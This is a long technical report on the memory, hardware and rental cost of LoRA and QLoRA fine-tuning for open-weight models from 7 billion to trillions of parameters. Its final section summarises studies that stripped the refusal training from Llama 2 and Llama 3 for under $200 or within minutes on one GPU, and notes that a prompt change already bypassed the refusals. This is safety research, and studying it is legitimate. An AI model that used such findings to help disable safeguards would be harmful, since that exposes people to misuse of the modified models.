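In their best-known result, Dettmers and colleagues showed that one 48 GB card can fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters in 24 hours. The model's weights take 33.5 GB at 4.127 bits per parameter. An adapter with 0.2% as many parameters as the model, a common size at the time, needs about 2 GB at 16 bytes per adapter parameter. That leaves about 12 GB of the card's memory for activations and buffers. The real margin was probably smaller, because the researchers list their finished 65-billion-parameter model at 41 GB.

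The paper compares this with more than 780 GB for full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. The 16-byte convention would give 1,040 GB.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports how long it took to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model, but not the card's speed. With frozen weights and recomputed activations, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, or 3.9 × 10¹¹ per token for this model. If the card sustained 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a plausible guess for hardware of that generation, it would have processed about 11 million tokens in the 24-hour run. That is more than enough to change how a model responds. In the same study, 9,000 example conversations produced better chatbots than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. A 33-billion-parameter model took under 12 hours on a consumer card.

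### Going down to 2 bits

At 2 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 17.5 GB, so they fit on the 32 GB gaming card that can't hold them at 4 bits.

Two bits allow only four levels per weight, so simple rounding destroys too much information. Yin and colleagues therefore use separate compression algorithms that choose the rounded values more carefully, then train LoRA adapters on the compressed model. Their method works with any such algorithm because it only needs a way to expand the weights when a layer is in use. At 2 bits, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090 with 24 GB. At 3 bits, that card could hold a 30-billion-parameter model, and the 65-billion-parameter model needed 48 GB.

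Accuracy stayed high at low precision on the tasks tested. Models with 65 billion parameters sorted short texts by genre with 97.2% accuracy at 3 bits, 98.0% at 4 bits and 98.6% at 8 bits. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 2-bit version matched a published result for GPT-3 with LoRA at full precision. But these are narrow tasks with many training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how well a 2-bit model would keep its general knowledge or hold a long conversation. Someone who wants those abilities intact would probably do better to rent a GPU with more memory.

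### Measured memory, from 7 to 120 billion parameters

Memory use depends on batch size and text length, so the table gives both where the researchers report them. Islam measured peak memory directly, and the other rows show which cards were large enough. All the Maeda rows come from a post on the Fixstars blog. Maeda tested the 96 GB card as an intern at Fixstars, a computing company that sells workstations with that card.

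| Model | Method | Texts per batch | Text length in tokens | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, 16-bit | 6 | up to 600 | 20.5 GB | Islam |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 6 | up to 600 | 10.8 GB | Islam |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LoRA, 16-bit | 6 | up to 600 | over 29.5 GB | Islam |
| Qwen2.5-14B | QLoRA | 6 | up to 600 | 13.3 GB | Islam |
| Qwen3-32B | LoRA, 16-bit | 2 | up to 2,048 | 96 GB card | Maeda |
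| Qwen3-32B | QLoRA, optimized software | 32 | up to 2,048 | 80 GB card | Maeda |
| LLaMA 33B | QLoRA | – | – | 24 GB card | Dettmers and colleagues |
| LLaMA 65B | QLoRA | 16 | – | 48 GB card | Dettmers and colleagues |
| LLaMA 65B | LoRA on 2-bit weights | – | – | 24 GB card | Yin and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | QLoRA, attention layers only | 32 | average 861, up to 2,048 | 96 GB card | Maeda |
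| gpt-oss-120b | QLoRA, attention layers only | 16 | average 861, up to 2,048 | 80 GB card | Maeda |

(Islam's figures are converted from GiB. The 29.5 GB for 16-bit LoRA on the 14-billion-parameter model covers the weights alone.)

The 13.3 GB for the 14-billion-parameter model looks low. It is only 2.5 GB more than the figure for the model half its size, but the extra weights alone should take about 3.7 GB at QLoRA's storage rate. The two runs may have differed in activation memory, so it seems safer to plan for a few more gigabytes, which would still fit on a 24 GB card.

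A 32 GB gaming card should be enough for QLoRA on a model with about 32 billion parameters. The compressed weights of Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-32B take 17 GB, and Dettmers and colleagues had already trained a slightly larger model on a 24 GB card. The table's Qwen3-32B row lists 80 GB because of the large batch.

### Does gpt-oss-120b fit in 65 GB?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters. Training it takes 65 GB of memory, according to documentation for Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning library, as quoted by a user in *Unsloth gpt-oss-120b finetune on DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. At QLoRA's storage rate, the weights alone take about 60 GB, which leaves about 5 GB for everything else. That may be enough to process short texts one at a time, but it isn't enough for much more.

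Maeda's successful runs used the same library. The 96 GB card handled 32 texts at a time. An 80 GB H100 also handled 32 short texts, averaging 117 tokens, but ran out of memory when the texts averaged 861, and Maeda had to halve the batch. With these larger batches, the runs don't test the 65 GB claim directly, but they do show that one 80 GB card is enough. (Maeda also puts the 4-bit weights at about 30 GB, which can't be right, since it would mean 2 bits per parameter.)

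The forum user's run failed before training began. The loading software stopped because it had assigned parts of the model to the CPU or the disk. The user's machine, a DGX Spark, has 128 GB of memory that the CPU and GPU share, so the loader probably miscounted the available memory. A reply in the thread mentions updated instructions, but nobody there reports a successful run. Machines with unified memory like this one can hold large models, but they train more slowly than a large graphics card because their memory and processors are slower.

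In Maeda's experiment, the library added adapters only to the model's attention layers, not to the experts, which contain most of the parameters. It trained about 6 million adapter parameters, compared with 67 million for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The training still visibly changed the model's behavior. After training on 2,500 encyclopedia articles paired with their titles, the model responded to an article with a short title instead of a summary.

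Adapting the experts in a mixture-of-experts model as well would take more memory, and how much more depends heavily on the rank. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) adapted every expert of a Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion parameters at rank 64. They trained about 2.6 billion numbers, which need 42 GB at 16 bytes each, while the model itself would take 16 GB at 4 bits. Rank 8 would reduce the 42 GB to about 5 GB. For gpt-oss-120b, even a few extra gigabytes would probably push the total past 65 GB.

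### Why real runs need more than the minimum

The size of the compressed weights is a poor guide to whether a run will fit, mainly because activations also take up memory. Qwen3-32B's compressed weights take up less than a fifth of 96 GB, but with standard software Maeda couldn't train the model on four texts at once in that much memory, even using QLoRA. With the optimized library, 32 texts fit. On an 8-billion-parameter model and short texts, the library reserved roughly 80% less memory than standard LoRA. The choice of software can therefore matter more than the choice between LoRA and QLoRA.

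Models of similar size can also need different amounts of memory because their vocabularies differ in size. In Islam's tests, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters needed 3.8 GiB more memory than Phi-3-mini, excluding weights. Islam attributes most of the gap to Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is four times as large as Phi-3's.

Loading a model can briefly take far more memory than training it. Many open-weight models come as 16-bit files, which the software compresses during loading. Memory use stays low if the software compresses one layer at a time, but if it loads the whole file first, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB. A ready-made 4-bit copy, like the one Maeda used for gpt-oss-120b, avoids this peak.

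The 4-bit format matters too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in a different 4-bit format from QLoRA's. Software that can't train through that format has to convert the weights to one it supports, and if it expands them to 16 bits, they take up 234 GB. Older cards can have trouble with 16-bit formats as well. The V100, a data-center card from 2017, supports only one, and some uncompressed layers of Islam's 14-billion-parameter model produced values too large for it. Training stopped working properly even though the reported error looked normal, and Islam had to compute those layers in 32 bits.

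Reinforcement learning needs considerably more memory than training on finished examples, because the model generates its own answers during training. The software scores these answers and makes the better ones more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache for generating text takes about 131 kB per token, so 32 answers of 8,192 tokens each take 34 GB, twice as much as the weights. Some setups also keep a second copy of the weights for the generating software. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, lists the weights held in memory and this cache among the first things to check when a run fails for lack of memory.

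### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Studies have disagreed for years about whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. According to the literature review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), later comparisons often found it slightly worse. One comparison, across more than 100 tasks, found LoRA about two percentage points worse on average.

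Much of the disagreement seems to come from the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the trained weights. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning's, and O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 33. Anyone who reuses a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA will undertrain the adapter and may blame LoRA for the result. Alderete and colleagues tested this on 400-million-parameter models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. The gap closed when they chose both rates with the same search, which they did for one of their two model types. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly reports that ten variants of LoRA reached about the same peak accuracy once each had a suitable rate.

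Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. At high ranks, LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same error. At lower ranks, it kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner the lower the rank. This suggests that small adapters run out of capacity.

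A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 44 million parameters, which could store roughly 88 million tokens of training data. This assumes that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, a figure Thinking Machines cite from earlier work, and that memorizing a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token, which is their own estimate. Datasets for changing a model's tone, output format or refusals usually contain far fewer tokens. Thinking Machines acknowledge that the calculation is crude, because learning a general pattern takes less capacity than memorizing the examples, and nobody knows exactly how much less.

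LoRA runs out of capacity when a model has to learn a large body of new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. According to a summary by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on both kinds of data at ranks 16 and 64. Rank 256 closed the gap for the question-and-answer pairs but not for the plain text. This fits the capacity estimate, since a rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model could store about 1.4 billion bits, far fewer than it would need for 20 billion tokens.

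Thinking Machines also found two weaknesses in LoRA that a higher rank doesn't fix. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, although both methods do best with small ones. LoRA also does worse when only the attention layers have adapters, even if those adapters have as many parameters as adapters on the other layers would. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2023 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model only when every layer had adapters. Maeda's gpt-oss-120b run adapted only the attention layers, so it would probably have learned a difficult task less well than a run that also adapted the experts.

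In reinforcement learning, by contrast, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information each answer provides, which is about one bit if it is scored only as right or wrong. Their run on 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that trains and serves models for customers, ran the most thorough comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on ordinary business tasks. They fine-tuned nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples per run. In all 72 matched pairs, full fine-tuning reached an error at least as low as LoRA's on text held out from training. A result that consistent is unlikely to be chance, so calling LoRA "the same as full fine-tuning" slightly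 overstates its performance. However, the difference was small, and LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When an automated judge scored the finished models on their tasks, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning. That judge isn't independent, because Baseten had refined the training examples until they passed the same evaluation.

The 98% may also be lower for larger models, because full fine-tuning's advantage over LoRA grew with model size in this study. But on the mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, LoRA achieved 97% to 100% of the improvement.

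Both methods can damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on one customer's task lowered the models' scores on the other three tasks. After about two passes through the data, further training stopped improving scores on the trained task and made the models worse at following general instructions.

### The price of an ordinary run

The table uses Maeda's timings to estimate what a typical job would cost. The job is fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 5,000 examples, the number O'Neill and colleagues used, with an average length of 861 tokens. The rental rates are Spheron's from November, $1.11 an hour for the 96 GB workstation card and $2.98 for the H100.

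| GPU | Examples per hour | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 3,600 | 1.4 | $1.54 |
| H100, 80 GB | 9,200 | 0.54 | $1.62 |

The H100 costs more per hour but finishes sooner, so the total price is nearly the same. By the rule of 6N operations per token, its 9,200 examples an hour equal about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed for a well-used H100. Maeda tested the low-power version of the workstation card, so the standard version might do the job for less.

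In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, starting the software and testing the result made the total time about 30% longer than the training itself, which would bring the cost here to about $2. Each trial run adds the same cost, but a user may not need many, because O'Neill and colleagues found that one learning rate for LoRA worked nearly as well as the best choice for each model and dataset.

A larger model doesn't necessarily cost more to fine-tune. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on the same 5,000 examples with the workstation card would take 41 minutes to an hour, depending on which of two speeds in Maeda's post is right, and would cost $0.76 to $1.11. The model has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, and Maeda's run adapted only its attention layers. The H100 was slower than the workstation card on this job because it spent much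 of its time waiting for the CPU.

Even the 24-hour run from 2023 would now cost at most about $27 on the workstation card, assuming the newer card is at least as fast as the one Dettmers and colleagues used.

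## Fine-tuning the largest open models on a workstation or a rented server

The largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, like gpt-oss-120b but several times its size. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion and uses 32 billion, according to *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running models. Neither model fits on any single GPU discussed so far, even at 4 bits per parameter. But training either one takes less arithmetic per token than training an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, so the main obstacle is storing the parameters, and ordinary computer memory can hold them.

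### Why storage and computation come apart

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, the layer computes

y = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(x) E<sub>i</sub>(x)

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i, p<sub>i</sub>(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the few experts with the highest weights. The model skips the other experts, but they have to stay in memory because the next token may need them.

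Most of the parameters are in the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters. That makes 58 × 256 × 44 million = 654 billion. Attention and everything else come to about 17 billion. Each token uses eight experts per layer, or 20 billion parameters, plus the other 17 billion, which gives the 37 billion. (NVIDIA puts the total at 685 billion, probably because it counts an extra module that predicts additional tokens.)

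The table applies the earlier storage and computation rules to both models and, for comparison, to an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. The times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed of one H100 used efficiently.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Ordinary 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 671 billion | 1 trillion | 70 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
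| Storage at 16 bits | 1,342 GB | 2,000 GB | 140 GB |
| Storage at 8 bits | 671 GB | 1,000 GB | 70 GB |
| Storage at 4 bits | 336 GB | 500 GB | 35 GB |
| LoRA on a million tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| The same, recomputing activations | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Time with recomputation | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

Kimi K2 needs 14 times as much storage as the 70-billion-parameter model but less than half as much arithmetic.

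The times for the two large models are optimistic, because GPUs process many small experts less efficiently than a few large matrices. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time of an ordinary 405-billion-parameter model but less than 50% of DeepSeek-V3's. Much of DeepSeek-V3's remaining time was spent routing tokens, rearranging them and starting many small operations.

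Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory for every stored parameter, whether or not a given token uses it, so Kimi K2 would take 16 TB, or 114 H200s before counting memory for activations. LoRA is the realistic option for someone without a cluster.

### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

The offloading systems described earlier for full fine-tuning copy each layer's weights to the GPU as they are needed. KTransformers, a system from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, instead keeps the experts of a mixture-of-experts model in ordinary memory and runs them on the CPU. The GPU holds the attention layers, which every token uses. In the 2025 paper *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues argue that this division suits mixture-of-experts models because ordinary memory is large enough for the experts and GPU memory is fast enough for the rest.

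During the forward pass, the GPU computes a layer's attention and sends the resulting token representations to the CPU. The CPU runs the chosen experts and sends their output back. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, and the CPU computes the gradients for the experts' inputs. The original version trains LoRA adapters in the attention layers and leaves the experts frozen.

Running the experts on the CPU greatly reduces traffic between the CPU and the GPU. At 16 bits, the experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V3 take up 22.5 GB. Copying them to the GPU over a link that carries 26 GB per second would take almost a second, and copying all 58 layers of experts would take about 50 seconds. The representations of 512 tokens take up only 7 MB, which crosses the same link in about 0.3 milliseconds.

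The project published its results for DeepSeek-V3 in KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before it answers, come from Moonshot AI's deployment guide.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | Two RTX 4090, 48 GB each | Two RTX 4090 |
| GPU memory used | about 70 GB | – |
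| Ordinary memory | 1.2–1.3 TB used | 1.97 TB, plus 200 GB of overflow on disk |
| Processor | Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C | Intel 8488C |
| Tokens per second | 40 | 47 |
| Time for a million tokens | 6.9 hours | 6 hours |
| Source | KVCache-AI | Moonshot AI |

These are the project's own figures. Moonshot AI's guide refers readers to the KTransformers instructions, so the speed it gives probably comes from the same team. Nobody outside the project seems to have published a fine-tuning run of this size with the system, which is a reason for some caution. KVCache-AI's notes give two speeds for a much smaller model, 530 tokens per second in one comparison and 228 in another, so it wouldn't be surprising if actual speeds differed from the reported ones by a factor of two in either direction.

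KVCache-AI says that two to four RTX 4090s with 24 GB each are enough, but 70 GB doesn't fit on two and would nearly fill three, so someone with standard cards should plan for four. The 48 GB cards in the test were presumably conversions, because Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 only with 24 GB.

The figure for ordinary memory is plausible, since 654 billion expert parameters take 1,308 GB at 16 bits. However, the software also stores a transposed copy of each expert matrix to speed up the backward pass, which would double that to 2.6 TB. So the run probably stored the experts in 8 bits, which the software supports.

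KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1* reports that this later version uses about half as much ordinary memory as the previous one. If the ratio holds for the largest models, DeepSeek-V3 would need around 650 GB and Kimi K2 a little over 1 TB.

### Why it runs at 40 tokens per second

The CPU's arithmetic takes only about a quarter of the training time. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, each update used 16 texts of 512 tokens and took 203 seconds. KVCache-AI counts 5.6 × 10¹³ operations in the experts for each text and measured the CPU at about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per second. At that speed, the experts take about 3 seconds per text, or 50 seconds per update. The other 150 seconds must go on attention, transfers and waiting, so better software could probably speed up training on the same hardware.

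Copying the experts to the GPU might even be faster for updates this large. Copying them twice, once for each pass, would take about 100 seconds, regardless of how many texts the GPU processed each time. But the GPU would need enough memory to process all 16 texts together, and real systems rarely use the link's full bandwidth. In KVCache-AI's own benchmarks, the later version of KTransformers was 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, an older offloading system, although the ratio depends on the model, hardware and text length.

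Reaching these speeds requires a recent server CPU. Intel's server processors since 2023 have AMX, a set of instructions for multiplying matrices. According to LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), code written for AMX reaches up to 2.1 × 10¹³ operations per second on one processor, 3.9 times as fast as standard software. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers* user guide recommends AMX but lists slower alternatives that work on Intel and AMD processors from the past decade.

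Memory capacity rules out more computers than the AMX requirement does. Ordinary desktop motherboards take at most about 256 GB of memory, so the "workstation" here is a server with a few gaming graphics cards. It also needs a lot of disk space, because the fine-tuning software described in the KVCache-AI guide accepts only 16-bit models. DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, so a user has to download about 671 GB and convert it to a 16-bit version that takes up 1,342 GB.

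Training on a set of African medical exam questions raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 58% to 79%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 14 billion parameters, rose from 6% to 48%. The smaller model's starting score is lower than random guessing would usually give, so much of its gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. KVCache-AI describes these tests, on single datasets of at most 20,000 examples, as evidence that the system works and not as a general result about fine-tuning.

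### Training the experts or only the attention layers

The original version of KTransformers trains adapters only in the attention layers, as Maeda's gpt-oss-120b runs did. Recent research suggests that these layers are the wrong place for adapters. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters to solve math problems and to classify the intent behind a request. They then measured how much general ability each model had lost, using one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

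| Parts with adapters | Average score on the trained tasks | Change in knowledge and reasoning, points | Change in following instructions, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Experts only | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Attention-only training did worst on every measure. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the difference, since each setup trained 50 to 54 million parameters on the Qwen3 model. At 16 bytes each, these need about 0.8 GB of memory. Adding adapters to the router made little difference to results on the trained tasks.

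In this comparison, all the experts in a layer shared one adapter. Li and colleagues also gave each expert matrix its own adapter. At rank 1, this averaged 68.5%, and the knowledge score rose slightly. Rank 2 averaged 69.1% with about twice as many trained parameters.

It seems odd that rank 1 should be enough, but an adapter inside an expert can do more than its rank suggests. An expert computes

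E(x) = D[σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux]

where D, G and U are its three matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. A rank-1 adapter adds ab<sup>T</sup> to U, where a and b are lists of trained numbers. This changes the output by

(b<sup>T</sup>x) D[a ⊙ σ(Gx)]

The part in square brackets depends on the token, so the change can point in a different direction for each token. A rank-1 adapter placed beside the expert could only change its output along a single direction. Li and colleagues found that the changes in a layer's output effectively covered 64 to 69 directions with rank-1 adapters inside the experts, and 21 to 25 with a shared rank-256 adapter beside them.

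This removes most of the memory cost of adapting the experts. At rank 1, the expert adapters that O'Neill and colleagues trained at rank 64 would need about 0.65 GB instead of 42 GB. For DeepSeek-V3, rank-1 adapters would contain

58 × 256 × 3 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 410 million

numbers and need 6.6 GB. At rank 8, they would need 53 GB, which would be hard to find on gaming cards but easy in a machine with more than a terabyte of ordinary memory. The later version of KTransformers can also train adapters in the experts.

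A small dataset may not give every expert enough to learn from. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a million training tokens give each expert about 31,000 on average. Routing is uneven, so some experts will get far fewer. The models in the study had at most 128 experts per layer and were trained on up to 80,000 examples. It is also unclear whether the ranking holds for a trillion-parameter model, or for a change in behavior that needs less learning than either task.

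### Buying the machine or renting eight H200s

Memory may now be the most expensive part of the Kimi K2 machine. Yuan and colleagues put server memory at $5 to $12 per GB this year, so 1.97 TB would cost $9,900 to $23,600. But if the $5 figure dates from before the shortage and server memory has since quadrupled in price, as desktop memory had by July, the price would now be about $20 per GB, or $39,400 for the machine's memory. This extrapolates from desktop prices, so the real figure could be quite different.

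Three RTX 5090s have 96 GB in total and cost about $19,500 at the Black Friday price. With memory at $12 to $20 per GB, the machine costs $43,000 to $59,000, not including the processor, board, drives and power supply. If the later version of KTransformers really halves the memory needed, the total falls to about $31,000 to $39,000.

The alternative is to rent a server with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of GPU memory in total. The usual arrangement would put 48 of the 384 experts in each of Kimi K2's layers on each GPU and send tokens to whichever GPUs hold their experts. In QLoRA's format, the model's weights take about 516 GB, or 64 GB per GPU, which leaves about 76 GB per GPU for adapters and activations. Some of that has to stay free, because NVIDIA warns that uneven routing can cause sudden peaks in memory use. A single server also avoids the links between servers, which are about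 ten times slower than the links inside one.

At $2.98 per GPU per hour, the minimum price assumed earlier, the server costs about $24 an hour. At the speed assumed in the first table, its eight GPUs would train Kimi K2 on a million tokens in one minute. Even at a tenth of that speed, the job would take ten minutes, compared with six hours on the workstation. Downloading 500 GB over a gigabit connection would take 67 minutes, so on a short job the customer would pay for more server time to download than to train.

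The cheapest of the full-memory builds, at $43,000, costs as much as 1,800 hours on the rented server. In that time, the workstation could train on about 300 million tokens. The server, running at a tenth of its ideal speed, could do the same work in about 50 hours for $1,200. H200 rental rates would have to be dozens of times higher for the workstation to be the cheaper way to train. The workstation may still make sense for someone who also wants to run the model every day or keep the work private.

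The main difficulty with renting is software. It has to handle compressed weights, adapters inside the experts and a model split across eight GPUs all at once, and each new model design can break existing tools. Renters pay for the server while they fix failed attempts, so a realistic budget is probably a few hundred dollars, rather than the roughly $50 that a smooth first session would cost.

### Hosted fine-tuning

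Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 TB, too much to fit in the memory of eight H200s. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with LoRA on 64 GB300s, Nvidia GPUs one generation newer than the H100. The copy of the model that generated answers kept its published 4-bit weights, and the training software sent it only the new adapters after each update. The model's score on a math competition rose from 43% to 77% in 12 hours. Those 12 hours amount to 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at the H100's rate, and GB300s presumably rent for more.

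Few individuals could set up a run like this, but a customer can pay a company that already has the model in memory. Fireworks, which runs and trains open-weight models for customers, offers LoRA training on Kimi K3. The customer writes a program that requests each training step, and Fireworks carries out the steps on a shared pool of GPUs. According to Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, a small reinforcement learning run with about 20 updates and 860,000 training tokens takes 30 to 60 minutes and costs about $65, or about $76 per million training tokens. The price includes the answers the model generates during the run.

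The host can charge this price because all its customers share the same frozen weights. It keeps one copy of the weights in memory and adds each customer's adapter on top. An adapter takes up only megabytes, so another customer adds almost nothing to the memory needed. With full fine-tuning, every customer would need a separate copy of all 2.8 trillion parameters.

In Fireworks' own demonstrations, small adapters quickly changed Kimi K3's behavior. In one task, the model had to combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and its reward rose from about 80% of the maximum to nearly 100% after about ten updates. In another, it had to cross a grid without falling into holes, and its success rate rose from about half of attempts to almost all of them. Fireworks attributes the quick gains to the model already having the necessary skills.

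A customer who trains this way gives up privacy and control. The training texts and the model's answers pass through the host's GPUs, so the host is technically able to read them, even if the scoring program runs on the customer's computer. The host can also reject data, stop a run, close an account or restrict who gets access. Kimi K3 training, for example, is in private preview, and customers have to request it. How closely a host checks the training depends on its policies and how much effort it puts into enforcing them.

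Renting a whole server gives the customer more privacy. The customer chooses the software, and the rental company would have to inspect the server's memory or drives to find out what the training is for. The company still controls the physical machine, however, and can end the contract. On a local machine, no other company handles the data or can stop the run, and the owner needs a network connection only to download the weights and software.

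## Removing the safety training of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by fine-tuning

Refusal is a narrow behavior rather than a body of knowledge, so the costs worked out so far suggest that removing it by fine-tuning should be cheap. Two studies with ties to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates AI risks, give the cost for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Both models are now old, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a newer one.

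*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the Llama 2 models, describes three methods of safety training. Meta first trained the models to follow its safety guidelines, then applied reinforcement learning with a separate model that scored replies for safety. It also had the models answer under an added safety instruction and trained them to give the same answers without the instruction.

### Llama 2 in 2023: one GPU and less than $200

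In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained LoRA adapters on 8-bit copies of Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They report that the largest model needed 70 to 80 GB of memory, which is consistent with 70 GB for the frozen weights and up to 10 GB for everything else. The table gives their results for that model.

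| Test | Original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 783 harmful requests (RefusalBench) | 95% | 0.6% |
| Refusals of 520 harmful requests (AdvBench) | nearly all | 1% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 62% correct | 63% correct |
| Choosing the sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 82% correct | 83% correct |

The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals with unusual wording. On RefusalBench, their own benchmark, a person also read every answer from the modified model. The researchers reported the higher of the two counts. The modification also carried over to a topic missing from the training data. The model refused only about a dozen of 103 additional requests about copyrighted material.

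These tests don't show whether the answers were good, because a model can comply with a request and still get it wrong, and multiple-choice exams are a poor measure of the quality of longer writing. The original model's refusals were also easier to bypass than the 95% figure suggests. A simple change to the prompt cut the original Llama 2 models' refusal rate on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%. With the same change, the modified 7- and 70-billion-parameter models never refused. For someone who already knew how to get around refusals by prompting, fine-tuning mainly made compliance more reliable.

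The $200 covers renting the GPU and generating the training examples with another model. It doesn't cover the researchers' time. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, a follow-up study, puts the size of the dataset at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. If each pair had 500 tokens, one pass through the data with recomputed activations would take

6 × 70 billion × 2.5 million = 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An A100 running at 40% of its theoretical peak performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so this would take 2.3 hours and cost about $7 at $3 an hour. The $200 therefore looks like a generous upper limit for a whole project, enough to cover data, several passes and some failed attempts, rather than the price of a single run.

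### Llama 3 in 2024: minutes on one GPU

Volkov also removed the safety training of Llama 3, using three methods. The first was QLoRA. The second trained even fewer parameters, which adjusted the model's intermediate results. The third, described in the next section, edited the weights without training.

| Model | GPU | Method | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | A100 | Standard fine-tuning | 5 minutes | under $0.50 |
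| Llama 3 8B | T4, free cloud service | – | 30 minutes | $0 |
| Llama 3 8B | One GPU | Fastest reported | 1 minute | – |
| Llama 3 70B | One GPU, presumably an A100 | Standard fine-tuning | 45 minutes | under $2.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | One GPU | Fastest reported | 30 minutes | – |

The times reported for the 8-billion-parameter model have caused some confusion, but they don't really conflict, because they are for different hardware and methods. A summary that Volkov published on June 19, 2024 gives 30 minutes and $0. The full paper, published on July 1 and still the current version, gives one minute in its abstract and five minutes for standard fine-tuning. It also lists 30 minutes as the time on the free T4, an older card with about a fifth of the A100's peak speed.

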